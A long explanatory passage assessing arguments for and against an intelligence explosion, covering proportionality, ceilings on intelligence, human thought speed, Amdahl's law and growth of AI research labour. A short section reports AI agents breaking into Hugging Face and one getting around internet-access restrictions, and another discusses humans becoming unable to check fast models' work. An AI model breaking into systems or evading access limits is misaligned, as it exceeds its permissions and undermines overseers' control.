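Thorstad's main evidence that intelligence need not explode is a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow much faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

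In 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly claimed that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially. He had asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential growth in intelligence itself. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so we should expect to add levels at a steady rate. Kurzweil still thought this was fast enough to meet his forecast for 2029.

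However, whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 400 points on the Elo rating scale corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and 800 points to about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of beating its original version. Walsh, a skeptic of the singularity, points out that exponential growth in intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepted that his own argument would almost certainly fail on some such scale.

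Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that does grow exponentially, and they now have one. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has been doubling every few months. But this measure too depends on a choice of scale, and neither it nor chess ratings show whether better machines are proportionately better at designing their successors. The most relevant evidence would compare the effort put into AI research with the improvement it produces.

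### One point on the curve

Thorstad also complains that Chalmers gives very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers used the example of Alan Turing, saying that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average human made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

Thorstad calls this evidence "local". It concerns one moment in computing history, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and cannot show that gains will stay large through a long process of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Using Turing as an example therefore confuses intelligence with skill at design, and it isn't obvious that his advantage in design was small.

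These are good criticisms of the example. Chalmers did not need the thesis to hold indefinitely, but even 49 generations is a long way to extrapolate from a single case. But he claimed only a prima facie case for an explosion, and he called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle that might make the thesis false.

Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck could hold up the whole process, and that growth will run into physical limits. He thinks these difficulties put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, and he is right that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom meets it.

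### Replies to Thorstad

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, defend the singularity hypothesis against recent critics. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments in its favour and faces weaker objections. They also defend strong growth, with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when it would occur.

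When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on a discussion forum, a commenter raised an objection much like Thorstad's. The commenter asked why more computing should supply proportionately more research, when linear gains in a model's accuracy take exponentially more computing. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an automated researcher would work on many problems in parallel and would not have to become more accurate at a single one. The commenter was unconvinced and asked whether five copies of ChatGPT would produce ideas five times as good.

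They probably wouldn't, but research also includes a lot of coding and testing that people can divide up. The reply shows only that a poor return on computing in one kind of test does not rule out a good return in research.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position, arguing that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change the abilities of AI systems enough in a short time to matter for safety. Thorstad does not rule this out, since he targets the more extreme hypothesis and says that some weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration.

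### Is intelligence a single quantity?

All these arguments treat intelligence as something that can go up or down, like temperature, which Kelly thinks is a mistake. Nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each animal is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Machines are also far better than us at some kinds of thinking and worse at others. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, and he considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase.

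The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a definition that avoids part of this problem. As Thorstad summarises it, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far it has to generalise. This makes intelligence easier to measure, but only relative to the chosen range of tasks, and a different range might reverse the ranking of two machines. Under this definition, a system can also become much more skilful through practice alone, without becoming more intelligent.

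Chalmers anticipated objections of this kind and showed that his argument does not need the concept of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, which he called G. Programming is a possible example, because better programmers may be able to write programs that are better still at programming. The argument also needs another ability, H, that we care about and that large enough increases in G will improve. If both exist, G will explode and H will explode with it, absent defeaters.

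This is a convincing reply to the claim that the idea is meaningless. Squirrels remember acorns better than programmers do, but that doesn't affect whether programs can improve programming.

But this reply requires evidence that G and H are connected, and the connection may be weak. An explosion in programming ability might do little for diplomacy or wisdom. Chalmers suggested that H might still improve indirectly. For example, a brilliant designer may be good at creating happy systems without being happy itself. He called the strength of such connections a substantive open question, but suspected that enough of them would exist to make an explosion interesting.

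### Being good at tasks and being good at improvement

Another objection, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that the argument confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. In 2016, neural networks had recently become much better at recognising speech and objects, but this did not improve their learning algorithms, which people still had to improve by hard work. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general, and average IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century.

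*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, a narrower usage than the one adopted here. Yampolskiy illustrates the same distinction with computer memory. A system that buys more memory of the type it already has will perform better, but it will be no better at improving itself. For that, it would have to invent a better type of memory.

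Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research, so if anyone could improve AI further, it could. That answers the objection for a machine that is already superintelligent, but reaching that level may require the ability that Walsh says is missing. Yampolskiy calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, because nobody knows whether intelligence can be improved in the way an explosion requires. His earlier paper *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) also left open whether a system could make an unlimited number of fundamental improvements.

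Walsh's evidence from speech recognition is dated because machines can now program, a skill that, unlike speech recognition, lets them work on their own algorithms. AlphaEvolve, for example, has proposed changes that help train the language model it runs on. So getting better at tasks can sometimes make a machine better at improving itself, when those tasks include AI research. But a few useful changes fall far short of the steady gains that the proportionality thesis requires.

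### How high is the ceiling?

Intelligence might also have a maximum. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter takes this possibility seriously, though he agrees with most of what Chalmers says. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a world that contains only games of noughts and crosses. A player who never makes a mistake is as intelligent as anything in that world can be. Faster computers would let it play more games, but not play them better.

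Chess has a perfect strategy, but no computer could search every line of play to find it. Programs can keep getting closer to it without reaching it. If perfect play scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the gains shrink towards zero. But if we convert each score I to 1 / (1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and their intelligence seems to be exploding. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a program that scores 0.999 is only slightly better than one that scores 0.99. But he notes that a tiny advantage can decide who wins a contest.

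He thinks the real world might work the same way. He and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave it a mathematical measure between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI, so real machines could only approach its score.

A ceiling on intelligence would rule out an explosion only if it were close to the human level. Kelly asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the maximum. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at or near the limit. Hutter also doubts that we are close to it, though he can't exclude it. Chess supports their view, since people had studied the game for centuries and machines still became much better than the best human players.

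Walsh agrees that human intelligence need not be near the limit, but sees little reason to think that the limit must be far above us. He adds that some mathematical problems are impossible for any ordinary computer, however powerful. Yampolskiy's reply is stronger on this point. He argues that a machine could be superintelligent without solving these problems, because it would have plenty of difficult but solvable ones to work on.

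A subtler possibility is that we are at a local peak, where more intelligent systems are possible but can't be reached by small improvements. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because designs can vary in so many ways. Designers can also recognize a promising idea that is quite different from current designs and go straight to it, which evolution cannot do.

### What if we decide to stop?

Even if the proportionality thesis is true and the ceiling is high, an explosion might still not happen if something prevented people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers called such obstacles defeaters and divided them into two kinds. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters include a lack of desire to build more intelligent machines and efforts to prevent anyone from building them.

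Chalmers considered motivational defeaters, such as reluctance to create more intelligent machines, the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Hutter agreed, although he did not think them very likely. Machines as well as people could be reluctant. An AI+ might refuse to create a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it realised that a more intelligent machine might not serve its interests.

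Chalmers thought a single AI+ determined to build AI++ might be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance if it were the first AI+ to exist. If other AI+ systems came first, they might be able to stop it.

He also reported discussing with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might block the development of AI+. The consensus was that it would not, because another country might then develop it first.

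Events in 2026 provide some evidence on both sides. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training its most capable models because an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The same month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to coordinate the pace of progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

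*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the president promised not to hold back AI, even as industry leaders called for care. In February, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

These events show that reluctance can interrupt AI development, as Chalmers expected. So far the interruptions have been brief or limited to individual companies, and OpenAI intended its pauses to give it time to improve its safeguards before continuing. Reluctance would prevent an otherwise possible explosion only if it lasted and every developer able to continue shared it.

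## Does the fixed speed of human thought let machines run ahead?

Good's argument needs machines that are better designers than people. Another argument needs only machines that are faster. Vinge relied on it in his 1993 essay. The argument has four premises:

1. Human thought has a speed limit set by biology.
2. Machine thought does not share that limit and can become much faster.
3. The speed of thinking limits the speed of progress.
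4. Faster machines will design still faster machines.

Under premises 1 and 2, human capacity is roughly fixed while machine capacity grows, so machines catch up and progress then runs at their pace. The argument also needs premise 3, because machines could think quickly without achieving much. Without premise 4, progress would jump to a higher speed and stay there.

### How fast do people think?

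Brain cells are slow compared with electronics. They communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that the average neuron in a mammal's cortex fires only a few times a second. *Brain* (2014), a paper comparing brains with computers, puts a computer's clock frequency at about 20 million times the highest frequency of spikes. That ratio is a poor guide to the speed of thought, because around 100 billion neurons work at the same time and a processor needs many cycles to do anything interesting.

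Psychologists get better evidence by timing people. In 1952 W. E. Hick asked volunteers to press the key for whichever lamp lit up, and varied the number of lamps from two to ten. Responses took hundreds of milliseconds, and the time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Later experiments put the rate at about five bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so choosing among eight lamps takes three bits. At five bits per second, each doubling of the number of lamps adds about a fifth of a second. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* points out the surprising implication that people process information at the same rate when the task gets harder.

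People also can't keep much in mind at once. George Miller estimated the limit at seven items, plus or minus two, in 1956, and Nelson Cowan reduced it to about four in 2001. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) cites both estimates and looks for bottlenecks in mathematical problem-solving. A mathematician with twenty cases to compare has to write them down and work through a few at a time. *Artificial Stupidity* lists further limits, including the psychological refractory period, a delay in responding to a second signal that comes soon after the first.

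### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister looked for a single figure that would cover all kinds of human behaviour. They began with an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister also told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so this count gives the same ten bits.

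To test whether typists are slow only because their fingers are slow, Zheng and Meister looked at a sport in which competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record holder studied his cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. According to The New York Times (2024), he then solved it in 7.5 seconds. He spent nearly as long looking as turning, which suggests that his hands were not the main limit on his speed.

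Other activities gave the following rates.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing among lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

Ten bits per second is a round number, and some of the spread in the estimates comes from different ways of counting. The figure for speaking, for example, leaves in much of the redundancy of language, while the figure for listening assumes one bit per character. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) lists several other estimates, including 40 bits per second for conscious processing and 52 for cognition. But the speed argument would hardly change if the true figure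 were 50 instead of 10.

A more serious criticism is that the measure leaves out unconscious signals, such as those that keep us standing and walking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including them would make the rate vastly higher. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the measure counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task. When someone solves a Rubik's cube, the decision to turn a particular face counts, but adjustments of grip and finger position do not. Jiang also leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans that the body never carries out.

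None of this helps much with research, which depends on deliberate thought. Sauerbrei himself found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". A bigger weakness of the speed argument is that nearly all the tasks have a correct answer that the experimenter knows in advance. The rate at which people make choices does not measure how good the choices are, and a chemist's best idea of the year might take only a few hundred bits to write down.

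The cause of the limit is also unclear. A single neuron firing a few times a second can transmit about ten bits per second, as much as a whole person does, so slow neurons can't be the full explanation. Zheng and Meister think the limit arises largely because we follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that our inability to think many thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery".

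Observations therefore support Premise 1 well, though nobody can yet explain why it holds. Zheng and Meister found one report of a person whose visual memory would have required about 100 bits per second, but no later study has confirmed that report.

### How fast do machines think?

Xie and Alanwar give 238 words a minute as the usual speed for reading non-fiction. Volunteers in a large typing study averaged 51 words a minute. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token of English averages about three quarters of a word. At 100 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service, a model writes about 4,500 words a minute, 88 times as fast as the average typist and 19 times as fast as people read.

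At one bit per character, the model would produce 375 bits per second, compared with the typist's ten. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The typist is copying text rather than composing it as the model does, and people compose much more slowly than they copy. On the other hand, a model often writes pages of intermediate reasoning for a step that an expert would see immediately. And bits measure how unpredictable a text is, so a page of random letters contains more of them than a page of proof. The fairest comparison would be how long a person and a machine take to finish the same task to the same standard, which will vary by task.

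Still, computers have no equivalent of the human limit of roughly ten bits per second. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two AI voice agents began a telephone conversation in English. Once each had confirmed that the other was an AI, they switched to modem-like sounds that no human could follow.

### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the 1956 conference that founded AI research, modelled what would happen if fast machines designed faster ones. In Ord's retelling, computing speed has been doubling every two years when AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. After two years they have doubled that speed again, and because they run on computers, they now think twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes them one year, and the one after that six months.

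| Doubling | Speed of the AI researchers at the start | Time taken | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10 | 512 | 34 hours | just under 4 years |
| 20 | 524,288 | 2 minutes | just under 4 years |

The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on converges to four, so in this model computing speed would become infinite after four years. Before then, the model would require people or machines to design and manufacture a new computer chip in two minutes. That isn't going to happen, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong.

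| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The first doubling takes two years. | AI systems can do all the research that people were doing, at the same pace. |
| The second takes one year. | Only thinking takes time, the AI systems move to the new computers at once, and another doubling needs no more thought than the last. |
| Later doublings keep taking half as long. | There is no minimum time for a doubling. |
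| The total is four years. | Computers can become faster without limit. |

The research effort behind Moore's law has risen about eighteenfold since the early 1970s, so a doubling has not always needed the same amount of thought. This makes little difference to the model. Spread over roughly twenty doublings, the rise means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more effort than the one before. If that continued, Solomonoff's series would add up to 4.7 years instead of four. Even if each doubling took 50 per cent more thought than the last, the total would be eight years. Acceleration would disappear only if each doubling took at least twice as much thought as the one before, because the extra work would then cancel out the extra speed.

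So the rising difficulty of research seriously weakens Kurzweil's extrapolation but is not enough to refute Solomonoff's. Ord mentions a different obstacle, which is that Moore's law has also needed growing amounts of capital, and faster thinking does not supply that capital.

Physics also limits how fast computers can get, but current machines are far from that limit. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, notes that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. By Takahashi's figures, a modern computer uses a few thousand times this minimum each time it switches, so conventional chips could double in energy efficiency about twelve times before reaching the limit. If speed rose in step, computers would become about 4,000 times as fast as they are now. That increase is far from infinite, but it would be more than enough to break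 the continuity of human history if speed were all that mattered.

### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh denies that speed alone would let machines surpass human intelligence. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, he remarks that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and he sees no clear reason to think faster processing could replace them. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

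Yampolskiy replies that IQ tests are timed, so anyone who thought faster would get a higher score. This is true of people who can already answer the questions, but it wouldn't help the dog. He also suggests that a dog might learn to play decent chess if it could be trained for thousands of years, and says that only an experiment on an accurately simulated dog could settle the matter. His best example is the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran fast enough. This shows that some abilities do depend on speed, at least when a task has a deadline.

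Training language models has provided some better evidence, which neither of them had in 2016. Xie and Alanwar report that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. Large language models train on 1,000 to 100,000 times as many. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need about 24,000 years to read a trillion words. The models learn much less from each word than children do, but their speed has made up for it.

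This suggests that speed can sometimes compensate for a lack of quality. But it worked only because researchers had found a learning method that keeps improving with more data. Nobody knows whether a dog's brain would keep improving this way.

Chalmers had taken a different approach in 2010. He treated an explosion in speed and an explosion in intelligence as logically independent, but thought they would work especially well together. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. If every later machine could do the same, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within four years. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would halt this process before then. He also accepted that speed is not intelligence, and to explain the gains in intelligence he relied on the proportionality thesis,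 which has its own problems.

Walsh's example of the dog doesn't fit Solomonoff's model, which starts from human parity, the point at which AI systems do a given kind of cognitive work as well as skilled people. An AI researcher at that level that ran 1,000 times faster could do a year's thinking in about nine hours. It might never have an idea that no human could have, but it could still try a great many ideas within human reach. Walsh's example is good reason to doubt that speed will produce human parity, but little reason to think that speed would be useless afterwards.

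### Waiting for the experiment to finish

A mathematician who thought 1,000 times faster could prove theorems much sooner, because mathematics requires little except thought. A biologist would gain less, because cells would take just as long to grow.

AI research is somewhere in between. It relies on training runs, in which a model learns from data for weeks or months. These runs consist of computation, so faster chips shorten them, unless developers use the extra speed to train larger models. Developing better chips requires physical work. Takahashi argues that to exploit new physical effects, machines would have to test their ideas by experiment, and that an experiment takes as long as the physical process it studies. Simulations won't always help, because modelling a new effect in enough detail can take longer than observing it.

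Such delays limit the total speedup according to a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for programs that run partly in parallel. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are spent thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days, but the waiting still takes 10. The project then takes 10.9 days, which is only about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast thought would make the project only ten times faster.

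In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The share matters enormously. With s at 100, the results are as follows.

| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times |

Under Amdahl's law, Solomonoff's two-minute doubling fails because faster thought can't shorten every step. Suppose manufacturing takes a tenth of the original two years, about ten weeks, and no amount of thought can reduce that. Ten doublings would then take about five and a half years instead of just under four, and no doubling would take less than ten weeks. Growth would eventually approach a steady exponential, consistent with Ord's proof that it can't become infinite at a finite date unless the cycles shrink towards zero.

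That steady exponential would still make computers about 32 times as fast every year. But if manufacturing took up one of the original two years, computing speed could at most double each year, only twice the pace of Moore's law. So whether Solomonoff's feedback leads to anything like a singularity depends more on how long other steps, such as manufacturing, take than on how fast machines can think.

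The share of slow work can change. Researchers with almost unlimited time to think between experiments would probably choose them more carefully, learn more from each result and run more of them at once. They might also replace a ten-day experiment with a two-day one. But running more experiments at once takes more equipment and computing power, and economists disagree about how severe a bottleneck computing power would be, meaning how much a shortage of it would limit the whole process however fast the other inputs grow.

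Even the ninefold speed-up in the example would compress a century of progress into about eleven years if it applied to all of science. So although Amdahl's law is a strong objection to unlimited acceleration, it is only a weak objection to an abrupt change of pace.

### Can people keep up?

People have been getting around the limits of their brains for thousands of years. Writing relieves working memory, and a university lets thousands of people follow different trains of thought at once, though they still have to explain their results at the speed of speech or reading. AI assistants can now search, summarise and draft for them.

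Elon Musk has proposed a more direct solution through his company Neuralink, a high-bandwidth connection between brain and computer, because he considers communicating through our fingers too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about ten bits per second, a rate a telephone can already handle. One implant they describe turned intended speech into text at up to 62 words a minute, half the speed of their example typist. Such devices can greatly help people who can't speak. Jiang expects better ones to bring real improvements at first, then diminishing gains, because a person still has to form an intention before a machine can read it.

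Ordinary tools may be more effective, but they may not be able to keep people from becoming the slowest part of research. Suppose an AI system takes ten days to design and test an improvement, and a person takes one day to check it. The person accounts for 9 per cent of the total time. If the AI system becomes 100 times faster, its part takes under two and a half hours, and the person's share rises to 91 per cent. An AI assistant that made checking ten times faster would reduce that share to half, but it would rise again with the next increase in the machine's speed unless the assistant improved human judgement just as quickly.

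People can also stay involved by making fewer decisions, since ten bits per second may be plenty for choosing goals. Zheng and Meister point out that a paralysed person could control a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words if the robot was good at predicting what its user wanted. Similarly, the head of a laboratory can direct hundreds of researchers without reading everything they write.

The drawback is that the model does more between one human decision and the next. A supervisor who reads at 238 words a minute can read about a twentieth of what a model writes at 4,500, and if the model became ten times faster, the supervisor could read only one word in 190. The supervisor would then have to depend on summaries, probably written by another AI system. People would still be involved, but they would be setting the model's direction instead of checking its work.

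Tools therefore delay the point at which people become the slowest part of detailed research. Handing the details over to machines avoids that point only if the machines are reliable enough to work without correction. People could also choose to slow the machines down. Organisers of tournaments in the computer game *StarCraft* have limited AI systems playing against humans to a rate of action that humans can sustain. An AI company could limit its research in a similar way, but it would risk being overtaken by a competitor that did not.

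## What happens when AI research labour outgrows human research labour?

A company can get more thinking done by running more AI systems at once, even if none of them thinks faster than a person. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider the total research done by people and AI systems. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. While AI systems do only a tiny share of the world's research, their rapid growth barely affects the total. Once they do about as much as people, the total must grow much faster, and technological progress should speed up too.

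Like the argument from speed, this is a gap-closing argument, in which machines catch up with people and progress then runs at their pace. The version about quantity has four premises:

1. AI research labour grows much faster than human research labour.
2. AI labour and human labour add up on a single scale.
3. AI research labour keeps growing after it has caught up.
4. More research labour brings more progress.

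None of these premises requires a machine to improve itself. AI labour could grow simply because companies buy more chips.

### How the total behaves

Suppose that AI systems initially do 1 per cent as much research as people, and that each year AI labour grows tenfold while human labour grows by 4 per cent. In the table, human labour starts at 100.

| Year | Human labour | AI labour | Total | Growth in the total over the year |
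|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 104 | 10 | 114 | 13% |
| 2 | 108 | 100 | 208 | 83% |
| 3 | 112 | 1,000 | 1,112 | 434% |
| 4 | 117 | 10,000 | 10,117 | 809% |
| 5 | 122 | 100,000 | 100,122 | 890% |

AI labour passes human labour just after the end of the second year. Each grows at a constant rate, so growth in the total accelerates only because AI labour, which grows faster, makes up an increasing share of it. Total growth therefore levels off, approaching AI labour's rate of 900 per cent a year without exceeding it. Faster growth would require adding feedback to the model, so that research speeds up the growth of AI labour.

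The starting share has little effect on when AI labour catches up with human labour. If AI systems had begun at 0.01 per cent of human labour, a hundredth of the estimated share, they would have caught up only about two years later. As with Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power, this is true only if growth stays as fast as the forecaster assumes.

### Where the growth rate comes from

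MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of people working remotely who would contribute as much. AI and human effort are equal when AI systems add as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. They estimate the growth of AI research effort from trends in computing because nobody can observe it directly.

They begin with training, where the computation used in leading runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also make each unit of computation go about three times as far every year. Multiplying the two gives 13.5, which they round down to "over 10x" a year.

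Developers can use this improvement to make models smarter or to make models of the same ability cheaper to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for simplicity that developers use all of it to make models cheaper, and that a tenfold improvement in training cuts the running cost to about a tenth. Price data seem consistent with this. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year.

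The computing power available for running models, as opposed to training them, grows about 2.5-fold a year. Ten times 2.5 is 25, so the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow 25-fold a year. This may be an underestimate, because it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these add another threefold a year. The figure also ignores the possibility that a smarter model is more useful than several additional copies of the old one.

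Some of the inputs are uncertain. The 90 per cent confidence interval for growth in training computation from 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Improvements in training may also lower running costs by less than assumed. According to a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, halving the running cost of a language model by making it smaller takes about four times as much effective training computation, not twice as much. A tenfold improvement in training would then make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and the number of AI workers would grow eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. Prices are more direct evidence, but they can also fall because chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits.

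For this argument, the difference between eightfold and 25-fold is not very important. Either is enormous next to 4 per cent.

The claim that AI labour grows "500 times faster" sounds more dramatic than it should because it compares percentages. Growing 25-fold in a year is an increase of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times the 4 per cent growth in human labour. But AI labour doubles about every two and a half months and human labour about every 18 years, so measured by doubling time, AI labour grows about 80 times faster.

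### Twenty million researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent recent version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper has 22 authors, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Tom Davidson. They think AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that this could compress years of progress into months.

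They estimate how many AI researchers a company could run by dividing the text its computers can produce by the text a researcher's work requires. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors count as one working day. So

10^13 / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers.

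If models became as good as expert researchers and still cost about as much to run as today's, a company with 5,000 researchers could almost immediately have at least 400 AI researchers for each human researcher. This would be a much more abrupt change than the one in the table.

The calculation is generous because it assigns all of OpenAI's capacity to research, though the company also has customers to serve. A system good enough to replace an expert might also need far more computation for a day's work than the tested models did. But even if the true figure were only 1 per cent of the estimated 20 million, it would still be 200,000.

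Chan and colleagues argue that so many researchers would matter because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's AI researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that ten times more researchers would speed progress up by as much. They may not have enough computing power for their experiments, just as a restaurant that went from ten cooks to a hundred in the same kitchen wouldn't serve ten times as many meals.

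The authors acknowledge four obstacles: diminishing returns to research, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs that last three months or more. They describe the evidence on whether AI research would overcome these obstacles as preliminary and mixed.

In their most striking estimate, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They allow for diminishing returns but assume that no other bottleneck emerges. They start with software improvements that double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. From past AI research, they estimate how much progress additional effort produces, and conclude that each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take 17 months, after which what now counts as a year's progress would take about five weeks.

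Here, each discovery enlarges the AI workforce that makes the next one, whereas in the table AI labour grows at a constant rate whatever the researchers discover. The result depends heavily on the estimated returns to research. For two of the three research fields behind the estimate, the range of uncertainty includes values at which progress would slow down rather than speed up.

### Can we add people and machines together?

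The growth rate of 25-fold a year is for the number of AI workers. To turn it into a growth rate for research labour, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that labour grows in proportion to the number of workers. They call this reasonable but admit that "there is room for disagreement".

AI research labour can outgrow human research labour without speeding up all of science by the same factor. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example. By one estimate, laboratory methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is 150 million years of work, and the world has only about ten million researchers. Measured by the human work needed to do the same job, AI labour that year was therefore fifteen times all human research labour. Yet science as a whole did not become sixteen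 times faster, because researchers need many things besides the shapes of proteins.

MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this mistake by defining AI research effort as only what AI adds to research overall. But on that definition, we can't use the number of copies running to measure how much labour they supply.

People disagree in a similar way about the AI tools that researchers use now. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see these tools as the early stages of a feedback loop, while others compare them to digital spreadsheets replacing paper. Spreadsheets do calculations much faster than clerks can, but companies treat them as tools rather than staff.

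The effect on research output depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose a laboratory's 100 researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try next. If an AI system takes over all the coding, the researchers can spend all their time deciding, so the laboratory does twice as much research. Ten thousand more AI coders would add nothing, even though AI workers would then outnumber people by more than a hundred to one. If the system could also decide what to try, each copy would be an additional researcher, and the extra ten thousand would increase the laboratory's output.

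So adding the two kinds of labour is a good approximation only once AI systems can do nearly all of a researcher's job. The surge would therefore probably come later than the table suggests. It could also be sharper, because companies would already have the computing power to run many copies when AI systems became able to do the last important part of the job.

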